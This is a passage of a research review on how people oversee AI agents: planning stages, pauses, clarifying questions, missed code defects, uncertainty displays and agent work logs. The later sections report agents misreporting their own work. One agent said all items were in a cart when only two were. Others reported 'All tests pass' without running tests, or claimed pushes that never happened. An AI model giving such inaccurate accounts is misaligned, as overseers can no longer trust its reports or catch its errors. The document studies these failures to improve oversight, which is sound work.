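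The studies also measured different things, and a plan can make an agent easier to steer without making its errors easier to see. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, in which 24 people used a spreadsheet agent with and without a planning stage. With planning, people spent less effort refining the result and rated the experience better, but the finished spreadsheets were not notably different. They gave more of their requirements by answering questions at the start and fewer by asking for corrections later, so planning may mainly change when people say what they want.

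People reviewing a plan may need prompting to look for what could be wrong with it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both had no clear advantage. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers might pick the less effective one.

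Some software developers already look for assumptions in this way. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who build a plan with an agent to expose missing details, or compare several agents' plans to see where they differ. These developers also list what the agent should not try to do. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) deliberately gives a vague request, then reviews the plan before the agent "does a ton of work". These accounts explain why people find plans useful, but *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) says it is still an open question whether plans lead to better software.

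### Catching errors along the way

Users can take part in decisions as the agent reaches them instead of approving a whole plan. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tested this with an agent called PISTA. In a preliminary study, eight people used an early version that paused after every step. They liked following the work, but five hesitated to correct it because they couldn't tell how a change would affect later steps. Three had trouble stating their constraints at the start.

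The finished version of PISTA begins with an editable list of decisions the user may care about, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses only when it changes data or calculations, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula it used and explains why. If the user corrects a step and the correction affects later ones, PISTA redoes those later steps in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

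Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version of the agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Average | PISTA | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per instruction | 12.9 | 27.6 |

Participants understood PISTA's work better and could correct it with shorter instructions. Some also described errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. One said the steps made them notice a formatting rule they would never have thought to check. These accounts are plausible because a finished spreadsheet shows hundreds of values and little sign of which decisions produced them.

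The evidence that people noticed more is weaker than these accounts suggest. People found only slightly more problems, and the count includes ones the software pointed out. The researchers also didn't plant a known set of errors, so we can't tell what share people caught with either version. Finding more problems hardly changed how much of the task they completed.

PISTA also made people trust the agent more. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work and saw this as an advantage. But on average barely half the task was complete, so less checking was hardly justified. The researchers suggest that trust is better founded when it grows through taking part, because users have seen how the agent reached its result. That may be true of the steps users examined closely, but the added trust could also make them careless about the rest.

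People can watch an agent work step by step and still miss where it went wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), some people tracing a mistake overlooked the step that caused it. The agent had carried on, so they expected it to correct itself later.

### How much attention is it worth?

An agent that pauses 40 times for 30 seconds each takes up 20 minutes of the user's time, which is longer than it takes to phone a restaurant. One Magentic-UI user said that watching the agent all the time "defeats the whole purpose". In a study designed to last 30 minutes, He and colleagues paid the group that took part in both planning and execution for an extra ten minutes. The PISTA researchers counted prompts but didn't measure time, so the shorter instructions in their study don't show that people saved time overall.

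Stepping in early can also save work. Several of Cocoa's users checked the list of papers before letting the agent summarise them, because changing the list later would have meant redoing every step that followed. Others let the agent continue while they read its earlier results, since they could still go back.

It is probably best for the agent to show a short plan and then pause at a few well-chosen points. Kumar's prototype limits plans to seven one-sentence steps. If the user skips a question, the plan states what the agent will assume. The user can also run the first few steps before deciding whether to continue. For the dinner, the user could review the plan before the search begins and choose between two or three restaurants before the agent books one, but would not need to approve every web page the agent opens.

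Choosing those moments is harder when work lasts for hours, because the user may be doing something else when a decision comes up. *JarvisBench* tests a second AI model that manages when the user and the working agents need to interact. With GPT-5.6 Sol in this role, scores on tasks with a single working agent rose by 4.9 to 24.7 points. It is still unsettled how strongly such a system should intervene, because better results have to be weighed against the demands on the user's attention and the disruption to the agent's work.

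## Do people notice when the result is not what they asked for?

Even when an agent involves the user at the right moments, the user still has to decide whether to accept the finished result. In most experiments with planted errors so far, people missed about half or more of the errors, and many felt confident about work that was wrong.

### Errors on topics people had just discussed

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who first answered clarifying questions accepted more faulty recommendations than those who got a recommendation straight away. The design also let the researchers see which errors people missed. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, including buying earbuds, renting an apartment in Chicago and organising a group dinner. Every decision had three parts, each with one hard constraint and one preference that the user hadn't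 stated. In one part of the smart lock decision, the constraint was that the lock had to be in place within a week, and the unstated preference was whether the user would install it themselves or have someone else do it.

The clarifying questions covered the user's preferences in two of the three parts. Everyone saw one recommendation that met all the constraints and two that each broke one. For people who answered questions, one error was in a part the questions covered, and the other was in the part they didn't. Recommendations in the covered parts followed the user's answers even when they broke a constraint. For example, people who wanted to install the lock themselves got one they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

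The list of constraints stayed on the screen beside the chat, so participants could find every error by comparing the two. The instructions told them to judge each recommendation against the stated requirements but never mentioned errors.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
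| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Errors named in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| Errors people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The drop in reading time was about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The overall rise in acceptance was smaller, at 0.38 standard deviations. People who had answered questions also felt the assistant understood their requirements better (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and saw less need to double-check its work (5.1 against 5.7).

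People accepted more faulty recommendations when the assistant asked questions, but they also accepted more correct ones, so the increase doesn't prove that they noticed fewer errors. When the assistant asked no questions, it chose between the possible preferences at random, which gave people more reason to request changes unrelated to errors. They requested such changes for 19% of recommendations, compared with 11% when the assistant asked questions. Some people who weren't asked questions may therefore have rejected a faulty recommendation for a reason unrelated to its error.

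A comparison within the group that answered questions is more informative, because the same people saw errors both on topics the questions had covered and on topics they had not. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error on a covered topic, but only 43% of those with an error on the other topic. They named 23% of the errors on covered topics and 37% of the others, which is almost the same as the 38% named by the group that answered no questions. So the questions seem to have made people miss more errors, but only on the topics they had just discussed. People who answered questions also read the whole recommendation about a third faster, but this had no clear effect on how many errors they found on other topics.

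This is awkward for designers, because a well-designed assistant will ask about the topics that matter most. When an assistant weighs whether a question is worth the user's time, it should also consider that the user may skip some checking afterwards.

### Does feeling understood explain it?

Zheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in grounding theory, which the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out in 1991. The theory holds that people in a conversation look for evidence that they have been understood well enough to move on. When a waiter repeats "no nuts", the customer knows the request was heard and stops thinking about it, even though the kitchen could still get it wrong. When an AI asks a question and then visibly follows the answer, the user may likewise feel that the topic needs no more attention.

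The ratings fit this account. People who had answered questions felt better understood and reported fewer requirements to keep track of, but their general trust in the assistant was not reliably higher. Grounding theory also predicts that people will become less vigilant mainly about the topics they have discussed, and people did miss more errors on those topics.

However, people may check a paragraph less carefully when they like it. On the covered topics, the recommendation matched what participants had just chosen, while on the other topic it followed a random choice. If so, people would miss just as many errors with an assistant that took the same preferences from a stored profile instead of asking for them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations and suspect that both play a part.

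A further experiment could separate the two explanations. One group would get recommendations that fit preferences they had stated in a survey weeks earlier, with no questions on the day. Another group would answer questions from an assistant that acknowledged their answers but ignored them when making recommendations. If the first group missed more errors than usual, a good fit would be enough to explain the effect, and if the second group did, the conversation would be responsible.

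People can also read faster about a topic they have already thought about, which may explain some of the time saved. It is a weaker explanation for why they accepted more errors on that topic, unless they looked for the option they had chosen and stopped reading once they found it.

Real users might do better or worse than these participants. The constraints belonged to an imaginary situation, and someone whose friend really has a nut allergy would probably check more carefully. But participants had a complete list of their constraints beside the chat, which few real users have. The experiment also used a kind of error that is fairly easy to notice. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken constraint, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's own source.

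### Silent defects in code

Programmers might catch more errors because they can run an AI's work and see what it does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and code with a silent defect for another. For the third, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

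The code with silent defects passed the same checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this defect, and neither would a sensible test of a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

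The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect this way | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect by any route | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

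Nearly everyone did some checking, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. People reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. The time they took was much more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

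They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing rate and amount of mouse movement didn't distinguish successful from unsuccessful checking. A company that measures its users' attention by counting clicks and keystrokes would therefore learn little about how well they check.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their ratings of confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect.

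More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. An agent can therefore help beginners produce code that they can't check, and practice with agents doesn't seem to make up for a lack of programming knowledge.

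In the second round, participants' checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Between the rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions performed, so feedback on missed errors may help people find later ones. But practice may also have helped, and one participant concluded from the feedback that "there might be a trap in the questions". People at work have no such reason to expect a trap. The feedback barely changed participants' average confidence on these tasks, which went from 4.17 to 4.09.

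The success rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the task about charges but 8% in another task. The improvement between rounds remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences between tasks.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

An obvious mistake can remind people to check. In interviews before the programming experiment, one AI user said that finding an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

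Dissanayake and colleagues looked for the same effect in the programming tasks. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This suggests a single success may be enough to make people relax again.

The evidence for this is weak because those 11 cases came from only six people. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. The failure may have raised this rate to 50%, but if its effect had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. Perhaps a success straight after a failure convinces people that the agent has recovered, but with so few participants, chance is at least as likely an explanation. Overall, people fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether these came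 before or after the visible failure.

If alertness fades this quickly, seeing an occasional failure won't protect users for long. With an agent that visibly fails once in ten tasks, people would be more careful with the next result and then go back to their usual habits.

### Finished work gets fewer questions

Experiments like these show what people miss when researchers plant errors, but not how often users question an AI's work in ordinary use. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides some evidence from 9,830 conversations with Claude during one week in January 2026. Anthropic used Claude to check each conversation for 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use, such as stating a goal clearly or checking a fact.

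In about one in eight conversations, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table shows how these conversations differed from the rest.

| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 |
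| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more direction but did less visible checking. One possible reason is that an artifact looks finished. A formatted report with headings gives fewer signs that something is missing than a rough answer in a chat.

But these data can't show that polish is the cause. Anthropic notes that people may ask for artifacts when factual accuracy matters less, as with the layout of an app, or may check the work where Anthropic can't see it, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The largest drop may also occur because users who explain their goals and give examples at the start leave less missing context to find later.

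Conversations in which users refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning. Users refined artifacts more often than other answers, so one might have expected them to question artifacts more too. But the link between refining and questioning is also hard to interpret, because any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer conversation.

The differences in checking are only a few percentage points, and the data record only what users typed, so someone who spots a mistake and corrects it in their own copy looks the same as someone who missed it. The figures fit the idea that people can specify more and check less, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiments.

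### Sources help more than explanations

A remedy helps people detect wrong answers only if it widens the gap between how often they accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If it just makes them suspicious of everything, they will accept fewer wrong answers but also reject correct ones.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. (This is a different team from the one that built IntentFlow.) They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with an AI's answer, which was correct half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

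| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people had no other information, they agreed with wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people guessed wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

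Showing sources helped people detect wrong answers. It raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Explanations mostly made people agree more with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was somewhat larger when the AI was right, but that difference could be chance. This is a problem for chatbots because they explain almost every answer.

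Even with sources, people agreed with more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people got the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they had links but didn't open them. Opening links may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may be more likely to click. When the AI was wrong, sources also made people more confident in their final answers, most of which were still wrong. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Bad links could make a wrong answer look more credible without giving people any way to catch the error.

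Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally, and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the lower agreement. Still, Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

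Sources are less useful when an answer is accurate but doesn't fit the request. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, every paragraph linked to sources that confirmed what it said, even when the recommendation broke a constraint. A user who opened them would have learned that the lock took two weeks to arrive, but had to remember the one-week deadline to see the problem. The research agents that Wen and colleagues studied had a similar problem, since their citations were about as reliable when they answered the wrong question as when they answered the right one.

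### Do warnings about uncertainty help?

AI answers can also indicate confidence, so that people know which ones to check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were seriously wrong, such as a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label for high or low confidence, a percentage, links to sources, cautious or confident wording, or none of these.

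People barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Signs of low confidence reduced the average rating from 3.77 to 3.62, and the drop was about the same for correct and wrong answers.

Confidence labels could still be useful. The researchers attached high and low confidence to correct and wrong answers alike, so the labels contained no information about which were right. If a real system were usually less confident when it was wrong, the same general drop in trust would apply mostly to wrong answers. The label would then help only because the system had detected its own likely errors, and users would be no better at finding errors that the system was confident about.

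People also disagree about what an AI's stated confidence means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the source. One person assumed high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified".

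Wording can have a much larger effect than these labels did. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These figures don't show whether the wording made people better at rejecting wrong answers.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

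All four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly, with no reliable difference between them. Highlighting individual words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% of cases to 73%, possibly because it made the rest of the answer look safe.

The diagram discouraged people from checking. Those who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less, yet were less confident in their own answers. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up, and a detailed record of an agent's work could have the same effect. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that models' confidence estimates are often too high, which limits how useful any display of those estimates can be.

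### Making people think before they accept

An interface can also require people to think for themselves before they can accept an answer. Researchers call this kind of requirement a cognitive forcing function. They borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early experiment with AI. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion with an explanation. Others had to go through a step meant to make them think, such as waiting for the suggestion so that they had time to form their own view.

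When the AI was wrong, people given a plain explanation followed its mistake in 64% of choices and picked the right ingredient in only 8%. With the extra step, fewer choices followed the mistake (48%) and more were correct (27%). But people given the extra step still did much worse than people who had no AI, who were correct 49% of the time on the same questions.

The extra step probably also made people reject some good suggestions. Across all the questions, they chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the step and 56% without it. Since they did much better with the step when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that their success when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

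People also rated the systems with the extra step as more complex. Those who trusted an AI more tended to follow more of its wrong suggestions.

More recent evidence on forced thinking is less clear. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, overreliance was lowest among people who answered questions about a plan's assumptions, but the difference was reliable only in comparison with people who answered "what if" questions. The difference from people who answered no questions could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the questions helped.

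A second analysis of the same data gives the opposite result. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that the odds of correctly judging a draft were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. This analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups. It also makes people appear to do better on faulty drafts, when the simple averages show that they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if correct judgements had been coded as incorrect ones, but Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Until this conflict is resolved, product designers shouldn't rely on this result.

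### Sending people back to their own requirements

Most of these remedies help people decide whether an answer is true. To notice that a true answer doesn't suit them, people have to compare it with what they wanted, and few of the remedies prompt them to do that.

Zheng and colleagues suggest some ways to help people notice when a result isn't what they asked for, though they haven't tested them. After giving its recommendation, an assistant could ask the user to compare one important detail with the original requirements. It could also show which requirements it has checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions. Since people were most likely to miss errors on the topics the assistant had asked about, it could recheck those topics itself.

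The wording of such a question would probably matter a good deal. A user who wanted one table could easily give another quick yes to "Are you happy with this restaurant?", but "The restaurant has two tables of four. Is that all right?" would show them the relevant fact.

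## What should an agent's record of its work show the person who checks it?

A user who reads "The restaurant has two tables of four" can see the problem at once. But an agent that has worked for half an hour may have made dozens of choices, and the one that matters may be visible only in the eleventh screenshot. Many agents therefore provide a trace, a record of their steps, reasons and evidence that the user can inspect. The hard part of designing a trace is deciding what the user should see first.

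### What agents display now

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit its plans, has a fairly typical display. One side of the screen lists the task, the steps of the plan, and a short description of each action with the agent's reason for it. The user can collapse the actions under each step into a summary. The other side shows the browser live while the agent works and keeps screenshots that the user can open from the matching action. The final answer comes with a summary of how the agent reached it.

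*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for people who run several agents at once. It draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Each desk has a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline of how long each part of its work took, the files it has written, and a console with the commands it ran.

The plan could show someone booking a dinner what the agent meant to do. The list of actions would show what it did, a screenshot would show what the restaurant's page looked like at the time, and a status label would show whether the agent had finished. But the person would still have to compare the booking with what they wanted.

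### A log nobody reads

Most of an agent's steps have little bearing on whether its answer is right. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs of agents that browse the web and marked every step a person would need to see to verify the answer. The agents took about 12 steps on average, and only three of these were needed for verification. The rest included loading homepages, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

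*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people check an agent's record of its work. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They liked the idea of leaving the agent to work and coming back later, but many then found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. One said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back". Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the log only if something in the answer seemed wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss wrong answers that look plausible.

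Experienced developers also take shortcuts when they check agents' work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers wanted oversight to be efficient and accepted that it would be imperfect. They found agents' code hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky, since participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed more than half of the silent defects in code that had passed its checks.

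### A summary that hides the error

A summary is quicker to read than a log, but the agent usually writes the summary, so it can misreport what the agent did. One participant in the Magentic-UI study ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's text said all three had been added to the cart. The participant believed it, although the browser next to the text showed only two items in the cart.

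Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much agents' final reports leave out. In 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, they compared the agent's last message with a log of its actions that the surrounding software records automatically. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 at identifying the kinds of action the agent had taken, where 1 is a perfect match.

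A report can reasonably leave actions out, because one that mentioned all 59 would be as long as the log. It should keep the few that a reader needs. The amount omitted gives no useful warning of problems, because the share left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

In some reports, the agent also claims results it never checked. In one session, it reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the text of the test files. In another, it said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. About a third of all claims in the reports were about outcomes like these, which a reader most needs to verify.

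The study can't show how common false claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its judgments by hand. The model found support for 67% of these claims, but the human reader found it for 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure. The 99 claims weren't a representative sample, so the human figure doesn't apply to reports in general either.

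They also looked at whether reports drift towards the original plan when the work departs from it. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads the file, edits it twice and stops. If its report describes reading, editing and testing, the report matches all three planned steps but only two of the three steps the agent took. Their index of drift is the difference between these two shares, here one third. The index rose as the work moved further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55.

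Some of this rise comes from how the index is calculated. The index can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains any part of the plan that the report repeats. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of drift than the correlation suggests. But if reports do drift in this way, users who approved the plan are especially likely to miss it, because the report describes what they agreed to.

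Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 professionals for *From Watching to Steering*. These professionals already had doubts about summaries that agents write themselves. They wanted records of what the agent had actually done, with evidence they could check.

### The price of an aquarium trip

Even an accurate log can hide an error if the agent makes an assumption without saying so. In the first Magentic-UI study, participants asked how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

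The calculation is simple subtraction, the cost of four visits with daily tickets minus the cost of the passes. But ticket prices depended on the day of the visit and on whether the visitors lived in Washington State, and the request specified neither. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price for the child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

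The family would need eight adult tickets over the year, so if each cost $5 less on a quiet day, the passes would save them $40 less. Three participants noticed that prices changed from day to day, but they differed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The question had several reasonable answers until the user chose which price to use.

Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. Magentic-UI prompted one about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The assumption seems to have come from the website's layout. Visitors to the aquarium's site had to tick a box to get the resident price, and the agent consistently left it unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum listed all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington.

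The researchers accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so these assumptions about the day and the family's home didn't count as errors on their own. Under a stricter standard, even fewer answers might have counted as correct.

Someone reading the log would see the agent open the right website, find some prices and add them up correctly, and would notice nothing wrong. A line such as "Assumed: not Washington residents" would take two seconds to read, and a family from Seattle would know immediately that it was false.

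### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter records of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design gave a written justification of the answer, with phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by a list of the assumptions it had made.

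Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They saw three tasks with each design, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. They could also open the full log at any time.

| Design | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
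| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart may have done worst because it drew attention to the agent's general approach, which was often sensible even when the answer was wrong. People who accepted wrong answers often cited the approach as their reason, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart of the aquarium task would have had the same effect, since a careful person would also look up the prices and multiply by four.

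The percentages make these differences look much more certain than they are. People detected errors in 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, only three more with each design than with the one before. Each design was also tested on different tasks, and some may have been harder. People spent about a third longer with the checklist and went back to the full log more often, so the extra checking may explain some of the checklist's advantage.

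Participants particularly liked seeing the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One preferred the checklist because it showed this, whereas the other designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any" reason for it.

On average, participants liked the checklist best and the full Magentic-UI log least. But the eight who also ranked the designs by how well they would support checking put the full log first because of its detail. People may think a complete record is safest, even if they wouldn't enjoy reading it.

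### More confidence, but no more errors found

The third study tested a display that combined the full log with the requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Selecting one took the user to highlighted passages and screenshots in the log. Twelve new people judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

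| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The paper's figures imply that people detected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new display helped people find errors faster, but it also made them more confident about the ones they missed.

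With so few people, the true effects could be quite different. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The interval for the change in confidence in wrongly accepted answers runs from almost no increase to a very large one, and that comparison is based on only 11 answers with each display.

The green ticks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. One participant said of the tick, "It just seems like it's 100% confident". Software that produced these notes automatically would probably repeat the agent's mistakes and add some of its own. A simple follow-up would be to test the same display without the ticks.

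Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so the quality of the record might matter more there than it did in the study.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design, HANSEL, which picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the evidence highlighted. In one example, the user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user could see the wrong location in the search box and correct it there without starting again.

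Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and an ordinary chat display with links to sources for the rest. Both versions included the agent's steps. Successful checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it, and average confidence across all the tasks was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without it. When the agent was wrong, people gave the correct answer 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% without it, a difference of two answers out of 28 that could easily be chance.

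HANSEL also changed how people checked. In about a quarter of successful checks with the ordinary display, the person first went straight to the web to do the task themselves. No successful check with HANSEL began that way, and almost everyone started from the pages the agent had used. Starting there saves time, but it won't reveal a cheaper apartment on a site the agent never visited. A participant in the Magentic-UI studies had the same worry about citations, saying, "We can only validate by the path they go through".

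### Looking up a fact and noticing an error

Other displays have made people both faster and more accurate, but on a different kind of task. Zhao and colleagues had eight people read the records of agents doing research, using AgentGUI for one record and a standard dashboard for another. For each record, participants answered 14 or 15 questions, such as how long the agent had spent on each part, which files it had produced and what commands it had run. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person's score of 50% lowered the dashboard figure.

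Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching tree and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, some of which asked them to locate an error or explain its cause. They got 95% right with the tree and 76% with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

In both experiments, people knew from the questions what to look for, and in the AgentGUI quiz they also knew where to find it. Someone checking an agent's work has to think of the questions first. Almost any display would make it easy to check how many tables the agent booked, but a user who assumes that eight people will sit together has no reason to check.

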